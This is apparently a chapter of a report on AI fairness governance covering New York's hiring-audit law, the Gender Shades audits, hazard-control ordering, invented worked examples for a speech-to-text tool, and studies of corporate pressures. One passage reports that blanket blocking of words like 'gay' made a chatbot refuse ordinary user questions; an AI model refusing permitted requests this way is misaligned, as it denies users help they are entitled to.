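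For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023 as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The study covered only employers likely to hire graduates of a single university. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that arrive only after an application.

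An employer with no audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove that it broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about the study, also identifies employers' discretion as a major reason for the low numbers.

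Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

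Selective publication can badly mislead readers. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 60 find a ratio below 0.8. If 3 of those 60 publish their audits and 27 of the other 40 do, 90% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though only 40% of the tools reached it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so people could compare the two only if they had a saved copy of the old one.

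They also found that many applicants' demographic details were missing, and that including those applicants could often put a tool's ratio below 0.8. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women who failed, the true ratio would be 0.70. A reader of the audit can't rule out this worst case.

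### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

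*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Those refusals matter because candidates can't complain about a tool they never learn about.

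Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, warns businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning is about the department's work in general, so it doesn't show that the hiring law is working better.

### What a public audit changed in 2018

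The Gender Shades study, an earlier audit of face-analysis software, had clearer results. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The researchers ran the tests in May 2017, sent the companies the results that December and named them publicly in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, so no company had narrowed its gap by making its system less accurate for them. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned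 women.

The follow-up had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so it can't show whether they were improving too. The three named companies may already have planned some of their updates. Still, large improvements at all three within months suggest that the publicity helped.

Outsiders ran Gender Shades, used the same photographs for every product and published all the results together, so each company could see how it compared with its rivals. The products' customers were software developers, who could switch suppliers. For the New York audits, by contrast, each employer hires its own auditor and posts the results on its own website, where few people find them.

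These studies looked at what companies published or changed, but didn't track whether disclosures altered the choices of buyers or job seekers. Wright and colleagues review older research from other fields, which found that notices help some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In one experiment, equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements reduced applications from minority job seekers.

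### Why companies hold back

A company that publishes a fairness gap may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the New York law at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. At the time, no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published their results. A lawyer might therefore reasonably conclude that withholding an unfavourable audit risks less money than publishing it.

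DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Privilege generally lets a client keep legal advice from opponents in court. The aim is to find and correct problems before a regulator finds them. This could help job candidates, but they may never learn what the review found.

The retreat of US agencies from disparate-impact cases has reduced the legal risk since 2024, but private and state claims remain possible.

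Companies also worry about looking worse than their competitors. If two captioning products have the same 6-point gap and only one maker measures and publishes it, a buyer comparing their documents will see a fault in only one. The company that published the gap may lose the sale, which gives its rival a reason not to test.

Requiring every company to publish the same figures would remove much of this disadvantage. Both New York studies favour collecting audits centrally in a standard format. A legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability for what they publish, might also encourage disclosure, but a broad one could stop harmed applicants from using their best evidence.

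### Who can act on a disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that it respects the buyer's judgement. The maker of a captioning tool doesn't know who attends a customer's meetings. An office where nobody has accent B might sensibly buy the tool, while an office where many people have it might choose a different one. Disclosure also lets outsiders check the company's claims. Gerchick and colleagues could show what was wrong with the New York audits only because employers had published them.

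Preparing a disclosure can also change how a company acts. Wright and colleagues think the New York law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

The argument against relying on disclosure is that it shifts the work of avoiding harm to people who can't do it. A candidate who applied to 50 employers and searched each one's website for 30 minutes would spend 25 hours and, at the rate in the 2023 study, find about two audits. None of the audits in that study included enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply, and none could show whether a human recruiter would be fairer.

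The candidate also has few alternatives. Under the New York law, the notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Someone who needs a job can't easily turn down an employer because of its software, especially if other employers use the same product.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the person reading the disclosure bears the harm and has a real alternative. Someone choosing a dictation app for their own use usually meets both conditions. An employer buying an interview tool meets only the second, because it can choose another product but the errors harm candidates. The employer may read an accurate warning about accent B, decide that the tool still saves money, and buy it.

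A deaf employee didn't choose the office's captions, but a clear warning could help them show that they need a human captioner. A job candidate could use a warning to ask for a person to listen to their recording, if the employer had to offer this. In both cases, the warning is useful only if the employer has to respond to the request.

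## Choosing between the responses and recording the decision

Safety engineers deal with a hazard in a fixed order. They remove it by design if they can, add protection against whatever they can't remove, and turn to warnings and training last. A fairness review can use the same order, fixing the fault if possible, limiting the product if not, and disclosing whatever harm remains. If a particular use would still cause too much harm, the company doesn't offer the product for that use.

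### Design, protection and information

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, follows this order. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from BSI, the UK's national standards body, gives examples of each step. A manufacturer can design a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice. If it can't remove a hazard through design, it adds protection, such as an alarm or a lead screen against radiation. If the risk is still too high, it gives users warnings, instructions or training. It then tests whether the measures work, checks that they haven't created new risks, and estimates the remaining risk again.

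The EU's AI Act and Microsoft's 2022 Standard have similar steps.

| Step | ISO 14971 | AI Act, Article 9 | Microsoft, requirement RS2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Make the device inherently safe | Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible | Design the system to avoid the failure |
| Protection | Add guards, barriers or alarms | Add controls for risks that design can't eliminate | Build a fallback for when the failure occurs |
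| Information | Warn, instruct and train users | Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them | Train the people who oversee the system |

EU medical device law ranks the responses most explicitly. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017) lists a manufacturer's options "in the following order of priority". The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, doesn't use that phrase, but it reserves protective controls for risks the maker can't eliminate. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to inform deployers whatever other steps they take, so disclosure doesn't replace those steps.

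Microsoft also has teams estimate how long each design solution will take and how long a fallback will take to start, which makes it harder to promise a fix with no date. But its own guidance sometimes goes straight to disclosure. For the transcription system that fails in a noisy emergency admissions area, Microsoft's Guide suggests telling stakeholders about the limitation. A team following the order would first try better microphones, then a fallback such as having a clerk type the details.

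### Reasons for the order

Each step down the list depends on more people doing the right thing. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lists its options "in order of decreasing effectiveness", according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to US defence purchasing.

The insulting names in the hypothetical tool's clinic notes show the difference. The tool can copy each patient's name from the clinic's appointment system instead of transcribing it, so doctors don't have to spot the insults. An alert for possible insults would work only when a doctor heeded it. A warning in the manual would be even less effective. If half the doctors read it, and those who did checked the name half the time, it would prevent a quarter of the insults.

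The order also affects who does the work. The company pays for a fix, whereas a warning leaves patients with accent B to spell out their names at every appointment. Reviewers who are trying to stop one group from getting worse service should be reluctant to choose a response that gives that group extra work.

Whether a measure is called a fix, a limit or a disclosure matters less than how much it depends on people to work. Removing a feature is a limit, but it can protect people as reliably as a redesign. For example, when Twitter showed a photo in full, its cropping software couldn't favour anyone's face in it.

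### When to depart from it

The sources differ on how much a company must do to fix a harm before it can limit or disclose it instead. The AI Act requires design work as far as is technically feasible, while the US military standard also allows for cost and schedule. There are three good reasons to release a product before its fairness problems are completely fixed.

Sometimes nobody knows how to fix the fault, as with many stereotypes in generated text and pictures. The team can then limit the product, but should set a date to review that decision, because methods improve.

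Delay can also deny people something they need. A deaf employee waiting for perfect captions has no captions in the meantime.

Finally, the current practice may be worse than the faulty product. According to NIST, managing the risks of AI that replaces human work requires a human baseline for comparison, though such comparisons are difficult to make systematically. Microsoft's Guide likewise has teams explain how people solve the problem today and what evidence will show that the system is better.

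US government policy includes a version of this exception. Under a 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI if they can't properly reduce its risks. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements if meeting them would increase overall risk, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

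These exceptions are easy to abuse, since almost every product benefits somebody. ISO 14971, as BSI describes it, limits this by letting the manufacturer weigh benefits against the remaining risk only after it has concluded that further control isn't practicable. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. A fairness review should also check that the people who get the benefit are the ones who bear the harm. Otherwise the company could justify almost any harm to a small group by pointing to the benefits for everyone else.

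### Five questions

The team can turn the order and its exceptions into five questions, and ask them separately for each use.

1. Does the use meet a stop condition? If it does, the company doesn't release the product for that use, or safely stops a release already under way. Under NIST's rule, the stop lasts until the company can manage the risk, so a limit that removes enough of the danger can end it.
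2. Can the team fix the cause before release? It has to retest every group before it answers yes.
3. If not, does a limit bring the remaining harm within the release criteria? If no limit does, the team compares the product with what people do now. It withholds the product unless it has evidence for one of the exceptions.
4. Who must know about the remaining harm, and what can they do about it?
5. Who accepts the remaining harm, and until when?

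Disclosure comes after the decision about limits so that a warning can't make up for a limit the team didn't want to impose.

### Captions: release with disclosure and a dated fix

No stop condition applies to the invented tool's captions, but even after retraining, the tool misses both release criteria for accents B and C in live meetings. Restricting the tool by not captioning speakers with those accents would keep deaf colleagues from following part of the meeting.

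The company releases the captions as an exception, because a delay would leave deaf employees without captions for any speaker, including those with accent A. It gives buyers the notice with the error rates for each accent. The contract makes two of the notice's recommendations binding: customers can't use captions to appraise or discipline staff, and they must provide a human captioner for anyone who depends on captions.

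The weak point in this decision is that speakers with accent B gain little from it. They get misquoted in front of colleagues, which didn't happen before. The ban on disciplinary use protects them from the worst consequences but not from embarrassment.

The release criteria stay at 12% and 3 points, because if the team relaxed them to 15% and 6 points, the captions would pass and nobody would have to keep working on them. The company sets 30 September as the date for bringing both accents within the criteria. The team doesn't yet know why the captions are worse for accent B, so the date is partly a guess. If the team misses it, the reviewers have to decide again, and might make the company pay for the human captioners.

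### Interview scoring: withhold

Suppose the team decided before testing that it would not release the scoring if transcription errors lowered any group's pass rate by more than 2 percentage points. In the earlier test, those errors lowered the pass rate for accent B by 12 points. Retraining has since improved that group's transcripts only a little, so most of that drop probably remains.

A recruiter could listen to every failed interview, but that would take so long that employers would have little reason to buy the tool. Telling candidates about the fault wouldn't give them a fair score. The company therefore doesn't offer the tool for scoring interviews.

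Human interviewers may also struggle with accent B, as a sales manager might point out, but nobody has measured this. The company could have interviewers and the tool assess the same recordings, with the candidates' consent and no effect on anyone's application, and compare the gaps. Until it does, the exception for cases where the present practice is worse doesn't apply. Waiting also does less harm here than with captions, since employers mainly lose the time the tool would save.

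Withholding one use can fail if customers can get the same result through another use. An employer could caption a recorded interview and paste the text into a separate scoring program, so the captions contract also has to ban this. The company should also check its usage records for recordings that look like interviews.

### Clinic notes: the sums

Missed drug errors, where a patient takes the wrong drug or dose because nobody noticed the tool's mistake, already rank first among the harms in clinic notes. Fixing the cause will take six months. In that time, clinics would use the tool in 500,000 consultations, including 100,000 with patients who speak with accent B. The team expects 50 missed drug errors in those 100,000 consultations. Such errors are rarer among other patients, and the calculations below exclude them unless noted.

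Suppose the doctors and pharmacists who set the stop condition allowed at most one missed drug error per 1,000 consultations for any group. Patients with accent B average 0.5 per 1,000 overall, but those over 75 average 3 per 1,000. The company therefore can't release the notes as they stand.

It could add a confirmation step, in which the doctor sees each drug and dose separately and has to confirm or correct it before saving the note. If this catches 80% of the errors that doctors now miss, then

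$$50 \times (1 - 0.8) = 10 \text{ missed drug errors remain}$$

$$500{,}000 \times 10 \text{ seconds} = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ hours}$$

For patients over 75, the rate falls from 3 to 0.6 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The step takes about 35 hours of doctors' time for each error prevented, and the total time would fill about 8,300 ten-minute appointments. Patients lose that time, but a few seconds in every consultation are easier to bear than a wrong drug. Using the step only for patients with accent B would take about 280 hours, but the software would have to infer patients' accents, and the step would no longer protect other patients.

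The team needs to test the 80% figure separately, because people often approve what software puts in front of them. It could plant 200 drug errors in practice recordings and count how many doctors catch. If they caught 160, the plausible range for the catch rate would be 74% to 86%, which would leave 7 to 13 of the software's 50 errors uncaught. Doctors may also grow careless after a few months of confirming correct drugs. If the catch rate dropped to 40%, 30 of the 50 errors would remain.

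Ten errors may not justify waiting six months for the fix, because patients will see their doctors in the meantime anyway, and doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes. The right choice depends on how many they make. The table gives four possibilities for the same 100,000 consultations with accent B.

| Missed drug errors if doctors write the notes themselves | Effect of releasing with the confirmation step | Effect of releasing without it |
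|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 more errors | 46 more errors |
| 10 | No difference | 40 more errors |
| 30 | 20 fewer errors | 20 more errors |
| 60 | 50 fewer errors | 10 fewer errors |

The company should wait if doctors would miss fewer than ten errors on their own, but if they would miss more, waiting harms more patients than releasing the notes with the confirmation step.

The team has to make this comparison for patients with accent B as well as for all patients. Suppose doctors' own notes led to four missed errors in every 100,000 consultations, whatever the patient's accent. That would be 20 in the six months, four of them among patients with accent B. If the tool led to 10 missed errors for patients with accent B and four for everyone else, the total would fall from 20 to 14, but the number for patients with accent B would rise from four to 10. A company that looked only at the total would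 release a product that made those patients worse off.

To find the present rate, pharmacists could compare past notes for 20,000 consultations with accent B against prescriptions and later medical records. If they found six missed drug errors, the rate would be 30 per 100,000, with a plausible range of 11 to 65, which is entirely above ten. The tool's figure is less certain. If the estimate of 50 per 100,000 came from only two errors in 4,000 test consultations, the rate remaining after the confirmation step could be anywhere from 1 to 36, even if the step works as well as the team hopes.

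A small pilot wouldn't show whether the tool reduces missed errors. In 10,000 consultations with accent B, the team would expect one missed error with the tool and three without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. But on the best estimates, waiting would lead to 20 more patients taking a wrong drug or dose, so it isn't necessarily the cautious choice. The company releases the notes with the confirmation step, tells clinics about the error rates, and lets patients ask for a note written by the doctor. It counts errors from the first day and switches the notes off if it finds five in any month, the number it would expect without the tool.

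### Who accepts the remaining harm

No standard specifies whether ten missed drug errors are acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the text of ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels. It notes that people judge a risk differently if it seems involuntary or avoidable, or falls on a vulnerable group. All three could apply to an older patient whose doctor uses software that works poorly with their accent. The AI Act likewise requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, so a company can't approve many small risks one at a time without also considering them together.

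NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Transferring is suspect in a fairness review. For example, a contract that makes clinics liable for drug errors reduces the company's financial risk but not the number of patients who take the wrong drug.

A named person should accept whatever harm remains, and the graver the harm, the more senior that person should be. US defence policy worked this way in 2012, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. A programme manager could accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk went to a more senior executive, and a high risk to someone more senior still. Whoever was responsible had to accept the risk before anyone was exposed to the hazard. A representative of the users also had to agree formally to any serious or high risk.

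That last requirement needs adapting for clinic notes, because doctors are the users but patients take the drugs. The company should also ask a patients' representative to agree, ideally an older person with accent B. One person can't consent for 100,000 patients, but the representative can refuse to sign, which gives the company a reason to explain its decision to someone outside its staff.

Microsoft's 2022 Standard has weaker escalation rules for fairness than for some other goals. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team must work with the reviewers named in the impact assessment on a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it. For a Sensitive Use, the Office of Responsible AI also takes part. The three fairness goals have no matching rule.

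Other parts of the Standard partly make up for this. Teams must escalate unresolved issues to the Office. If a Sensitive Use requires stricter quality checks than the system's ordinary uses and the system fails them, the Office decides how to proceed. After release, a team must also make a plan if a system no longer meets a target, including a fairness target, but this wording arguably doesn't cover a product that never met its target. A company copying the Standard would do better to apply the human oversight rule to fairness as well.

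Acceptance also needs an end date. The waivers that US agencies can grant themselves are a useful model, since an official has to certify them every year and can revoke them. Agencies must also publish them and report them to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If a fix is on the way, the natural end date is the day the fix is due. If that day passes without a new decision, the company should stop the use, because busy people ignore dates that are only reminders.

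### The decision record

Microsoft's template for impact assessments is a good starting point for the record. It covers the uses, the groups at risk, the harms and the team's first ideas for reducing them, and ends with each reviewer's name, role, comments and date of review. It has no separate space for the options the team rejected, so a later reader would struggle to tell whether the team had considered waiting. It also has no separate space for the harm that remains or the date approval expires.

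The record for the clinic notes could fit on a page (all the details are invented).

| Entry | Clinic notes |
|---|---|
| Use | Doctors turning consultations into notes for the medical record |
| Harm | A patient takes the wrong drug or dose because of an error in the note |
| Group | Patients with accent B, especially those over 75 |
| Evidence | Two missed errors in 4,000 test consultations; 160 of 200 planted errors caught; six missed errors in 20,000 consultations without the tool |
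| Decision | Release on 1 February with the confirmation step |
| Options rejected | Release without the step: breaks the stop condition. Wait for the fix: about 20 more missed errors. Leave drugs blank for doctors to type: about as many errors as notes written without the tool |
| Remaining harm | About 10 missed drug errors in six months, perhaps six of them among patients over 75 |
| Signed by | The chief medical officer, with the agreement of the patients' representative |
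| Expires | 31 July, when the fix is due |

The record should include the reasons for rejecting each option. If the pharmacists later find that doctors' own notes lead to only five errors, anyone reading the record can see that the case for releasing early no longer holds. The remaining harm should be recorded as a number over a stated period, because "low residual risk" could mean one injury or fifty.

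The company needs a record for interview scoring too. Without one, a new manager could find a working product that nobody is selling and launch it, not knowing that the company stopped it because of a test. The record would list the evidence needed to reverse the decision, including a new comparison of pass rates before and after people correct the transcripts.

### What reopens a decision

The team should reopen the decision before its expiry date in four situations.

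A new use is the most obvious reason to revisit the decision. If hospital wards want to use a system built for clinic notes, the patients will be sicker and the drugs stronger, so the same number of errors could do far more damage. Microsoft has teams decide whether the existing system can support a new use, needs more work first, or can't support it at all.

Someone who accepted a product's risk at one release stage hasn't accepted the risk at the next, even if the software stays the same. When a product goes from a preview in a few clinics to general sale, an error rate that meant one injured patient a year may mean 20.

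Live data outside the criteria should also trigger a review. For the clinic notes, that means five missed drug errors in a month, or a rate above one in 1,000 for any group. Clinics won't report every error, because some patients recover without anyone learning the cause, so pharmacists also have to check a random sample of notes against the recordings. If a risk turns out to be higher or lower than the company thought, someone has to accept the new figure. The US military standard has this rule for equipment already in service, as AcqNotes' *Element 7* explains.

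An incident is harder to interpret. The record already includes an estimate of about ten missed drug errors, so the first one doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The team should still find out whether the doctor used the confirmation step, whether the patient belonged to a group the team hadn't tested, and whether the injury was worse than it had assumed. NIST also recommends telling affected communities about incidents, which here means patients as well as the clinics that bought the tool.

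Reopening a decision protects people only if the company can act on the result. Microsoft's Standard has teams document how long it would take to turn a feature off or return to an earlier version everywhere. Suppose the confirmation step stopped working and the company needed four weeks to switch off the notes in every clinic. At the original error rate, about eight more patients with accent B would take a wrong drug or dose in that time. The company should therefore test that it can switch the notes off before it releases them.

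## How company pressures change the order

The ranking procedure described earlier assumes that a team will put the worst harms first. Researchers who have studied product teams found that convenience, customers and publicity also affect the order. These pressures start when a team chooses which groups to test.

### How teams choose whom to test first

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a product manager from each team. Seven teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops to plan a test of how well their product worked for different groups. Each team named more affected people than one test could cover, so the researchers asked which people it would put first.

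Participants debated which harms to address first more than any other part of the exercise. They considered how severe each harm seemed, how easily they could get data or close the gap, how much bad publicity the company might get, and what customers and markets wanted.

Severity is the reason closest to the United Nations principles, but the teams had to guess how severe a harm was because many could not ask the people affected. Some participants proposed multiplying the severity of a harm by the affected group's share of users, which favours large groups, as a points system does.

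Three of the seven teams would also consider how easily they could close a gap. One participant's team, for example, had quickly dealt with British English, though Madaio and colleagues point out that its speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results. Other participants favoured groups for which they already had data, which leaves long-neglected groups until last.

A chatbot developer said the team tried to catch offensive replies before a user's complaint went viral. Publicity can indicate real harm, and one participant thought harm to speakers of African American English ranked high for severity and fairly high for publicity. But prioritising harms by publicity favours people who use social media and can attract attention there.

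Customers' wishes can have mixed effects. One team made fraud-detection software for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted it to be as strict as possible, while the commercial side wanted it to flag fewer people, and the team gave in to the commercial side. That probably helped people whose honest payments the stricter software would have flagged, though nobody had asked them what they wanted.

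On almost every team, participants said their company sorted markets into tiers and launched in the most valuable ones first. One manager worried that if a tool makes people more productive, speakers of a lower-tier language who get it two years late will fall further behind.

Madaio and colleagues argue that all four reasons can deepen existing inequality. Groups with little money, data or influence tend to do badly on each of them.

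The hypothetical speech-to-text tool shows how much the choice of reason matters. Suppose it has three more faults, and its makers can start only one repair this month. (The details are invented.)

| Fault | People affected | What happens to them | Work needed | Who has complained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spellings come out as American ones | 40,000 | They correct their documents | One week | The largest customer |
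| A surname comes out as an insult | 300 | Colleagues see the insult in captions | Two weeks | The maker of a viral video |
| The tool garbles the speech of people who stammer | 900 | Colleagues who rely on captions can't follow them | Six months, with new recordings | Nobody |

If the harms are ranked by what happens to each person, the stammering issue comes first and the spelling issue last. Ranking them by ease of repair exactly reverses that order. The surname issue comes first if they are ranked by publicity, while the largest customer would put the spelling issue first.

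The workshops were a planning exercise for volunteers, and six of the seven teams worked on language products. They show how the participants reasoned about priorities, but not which faults their companies later fixed.

### Patches made for fear of side effects

An earlier study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), found that teams also hold back from thorough repairs because they fear making something else worse. It drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies, followed by a survey of 267 people across the industry.

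One interviewee, who developed image-captioning software, said that a change could improve the team's metrics and still annoy users, who noticed when their own results got worse. To avoid this, several teams made many small patches, such as blocking a particular output, instead of fixing the underlying cause. Interviewees said that some of these patches created new unfairness because the blocking harmed certain users. For example, if a company blocked every message containing the word "gay" to stop its chatbot from producing slurs, the chatbot would also refuse gay users' ordinary questions that included the word.

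A narrow change is sometimes enough. One team found that its captions often called women doctors "nurses", so it replaced both job titles with "healthcare professional". This removed the stereotype from the captions, but users could no longer tell doctors from nurses. The underlying model presumably still made the same error.

Many teams learned of problems from complaints or the press. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 21% said "a lot" or "a great deal" and 36% said "not at all". The researchers had sought out teams whose products had received bad press, and they thought their interviewees might be unusually motivated, so other teams may have been doing less.

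### What newer studies found

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and many companies have since introduced formal reviews. Newer research suggests that the same pressures persist.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries about how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen practitioners, not necessarily the same ones, put product features ahead of fairness.

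One data science manager said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody explicitly made it a product requirement. A developer whose project had no such requirement said they had faced no trade-off. But two participants said they would extend a deadline if fairness needed more time. Most of the interviewees worked in teams of four to 12 people, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2019 survey and may not describe large companies.

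For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from industry and universities about what gets in the way of good testing. Practitioners must balance competing interests and win their colleagues' support, and they may lack the power or access they need. Smith and colleagues found that practitioners respond by settling for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one. That can be sensible, but a team that hasn't written down its release criteria can call almost any evaluation satisfactory.

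Some staff don't think the review concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; RAI stands for "responsible AI") draws on about 22 hours of observing work at one technology organisation in 2023. A governance team there had written templates and coached staff in using them, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness. Another team filled in the templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, they were immediately told there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe.

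In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Where companies offered few resources or incentives for fairness work, practitioners often added it to existing requirements, such as privacy assessments, but worried that this compromised the fairness work.

Central rules don't remove the competition for resources. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 impact assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight people there for *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*. The platform had one set of requirements for all teams, but resources and priorities were still among the main obstacles. The assessments covered systems that product teams had identified as high priority, so they could have missed a harmful system that its own team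 thought unimportant.

Kenneth Holstein and Michael Madaio each co-wrote three of these seven studies, so the studies are not all independent. Boufaied and colleagues, none of whom worked on the other studies, found much the same pattern.

### Automated reviews at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has tried to speed up its product reviews by automating them. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

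Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for example when the risks are new or the team asks for a review.

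Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for new and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents NPR saw showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

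In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, wrote in a memo that automation had made the results "more accurate and reliable".

Protti (2026) sets out Meta's case in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts often used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Now AI usually makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most serious cases. The software can also scan a proposal before testing begins, when faults are easier to correct.

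These are good reasons to automate part of the work. But Protti gives no figure for how often the software misses a risk, so outsiders can't check the claim of greater accuracy. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, reject the whole approach. They argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI isn't suited to assessing these risks.

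The reports about Meta cover privacy, safety and harmful content, not gaps between groups. They still matter for fairness, because a company that has added its fairness questions to a privacy review will automate both together. An automated review also depends on staff's answers. The data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that a project raised no concerns would probably have answered a questionnaire the same way, and the software might then have classed the project as low-risk. Staff are less likely to make this mistake when asked factual questions, such as whether a product scores job applicants, than when asked to judge the risk.

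An audit of automated decisions should include a random sample that reviewers assess without seeing the software's decisions. Suppose software approves 18,000 changes a year and reviewers recheck 300 of them. If they find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that the software wrongly approved fewer than 1%. That could still be almost 180 changes, so the company should check a larger share of the changes that could do serious harm.

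### What a limited budget can justify

Companies have a fair argument for considering cost and market size. No team can test every combination of age, gender and accent at once, so some groups have to wait. A larger market can also have more affected people, even if the fault harms a smaller share of its users. If a fault harms 2% of users in a market of 50 million and 20% in a market of one million, fixing it first in the larger market helps a million people instead of 200,000.

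Slow reviews can also defeat their purpose. If a change to a button's colour takes as long to approve as a new way of scoring job applicants, staff will look for ways round the process, or fill in the forms after the work is done. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that companies need more AI to move quickly and keep quality high, because "humans can only do so much". Harbath also said people must check those systems.

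This argument justifies a short review for routine changes, and it can be used to decide which harm to fix first when the harms are about equally serious. It allows the makers of the speech-to-text tool to correct the spellings this week, provided they also order recordings from people who stammer.

Company pressure doesn't justify leaving the worst harm without a budget or a date, or selling a product to people for whom the company hasn't tested it. A shortage of money may explain why a company has tested its product in only two languages, but not why it sells the product in ten. In the smaller market above, where the fault harms one user in five, the company should consider delaying the launch if the harm is serious.

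A company also can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a fault is harmless, since people who stammer may have stopped using the captions. Publicity can still be useful, as the large improvements after the Gender Shades audit suggest, but a company shouldn't use it to judge how severe a harm is.

### Signs of distortion and what to do about them

An outsider can recognise some of these distortions from public information, such as when a company sells a product in a language for which it reports no test results. Others show up only in internal records.

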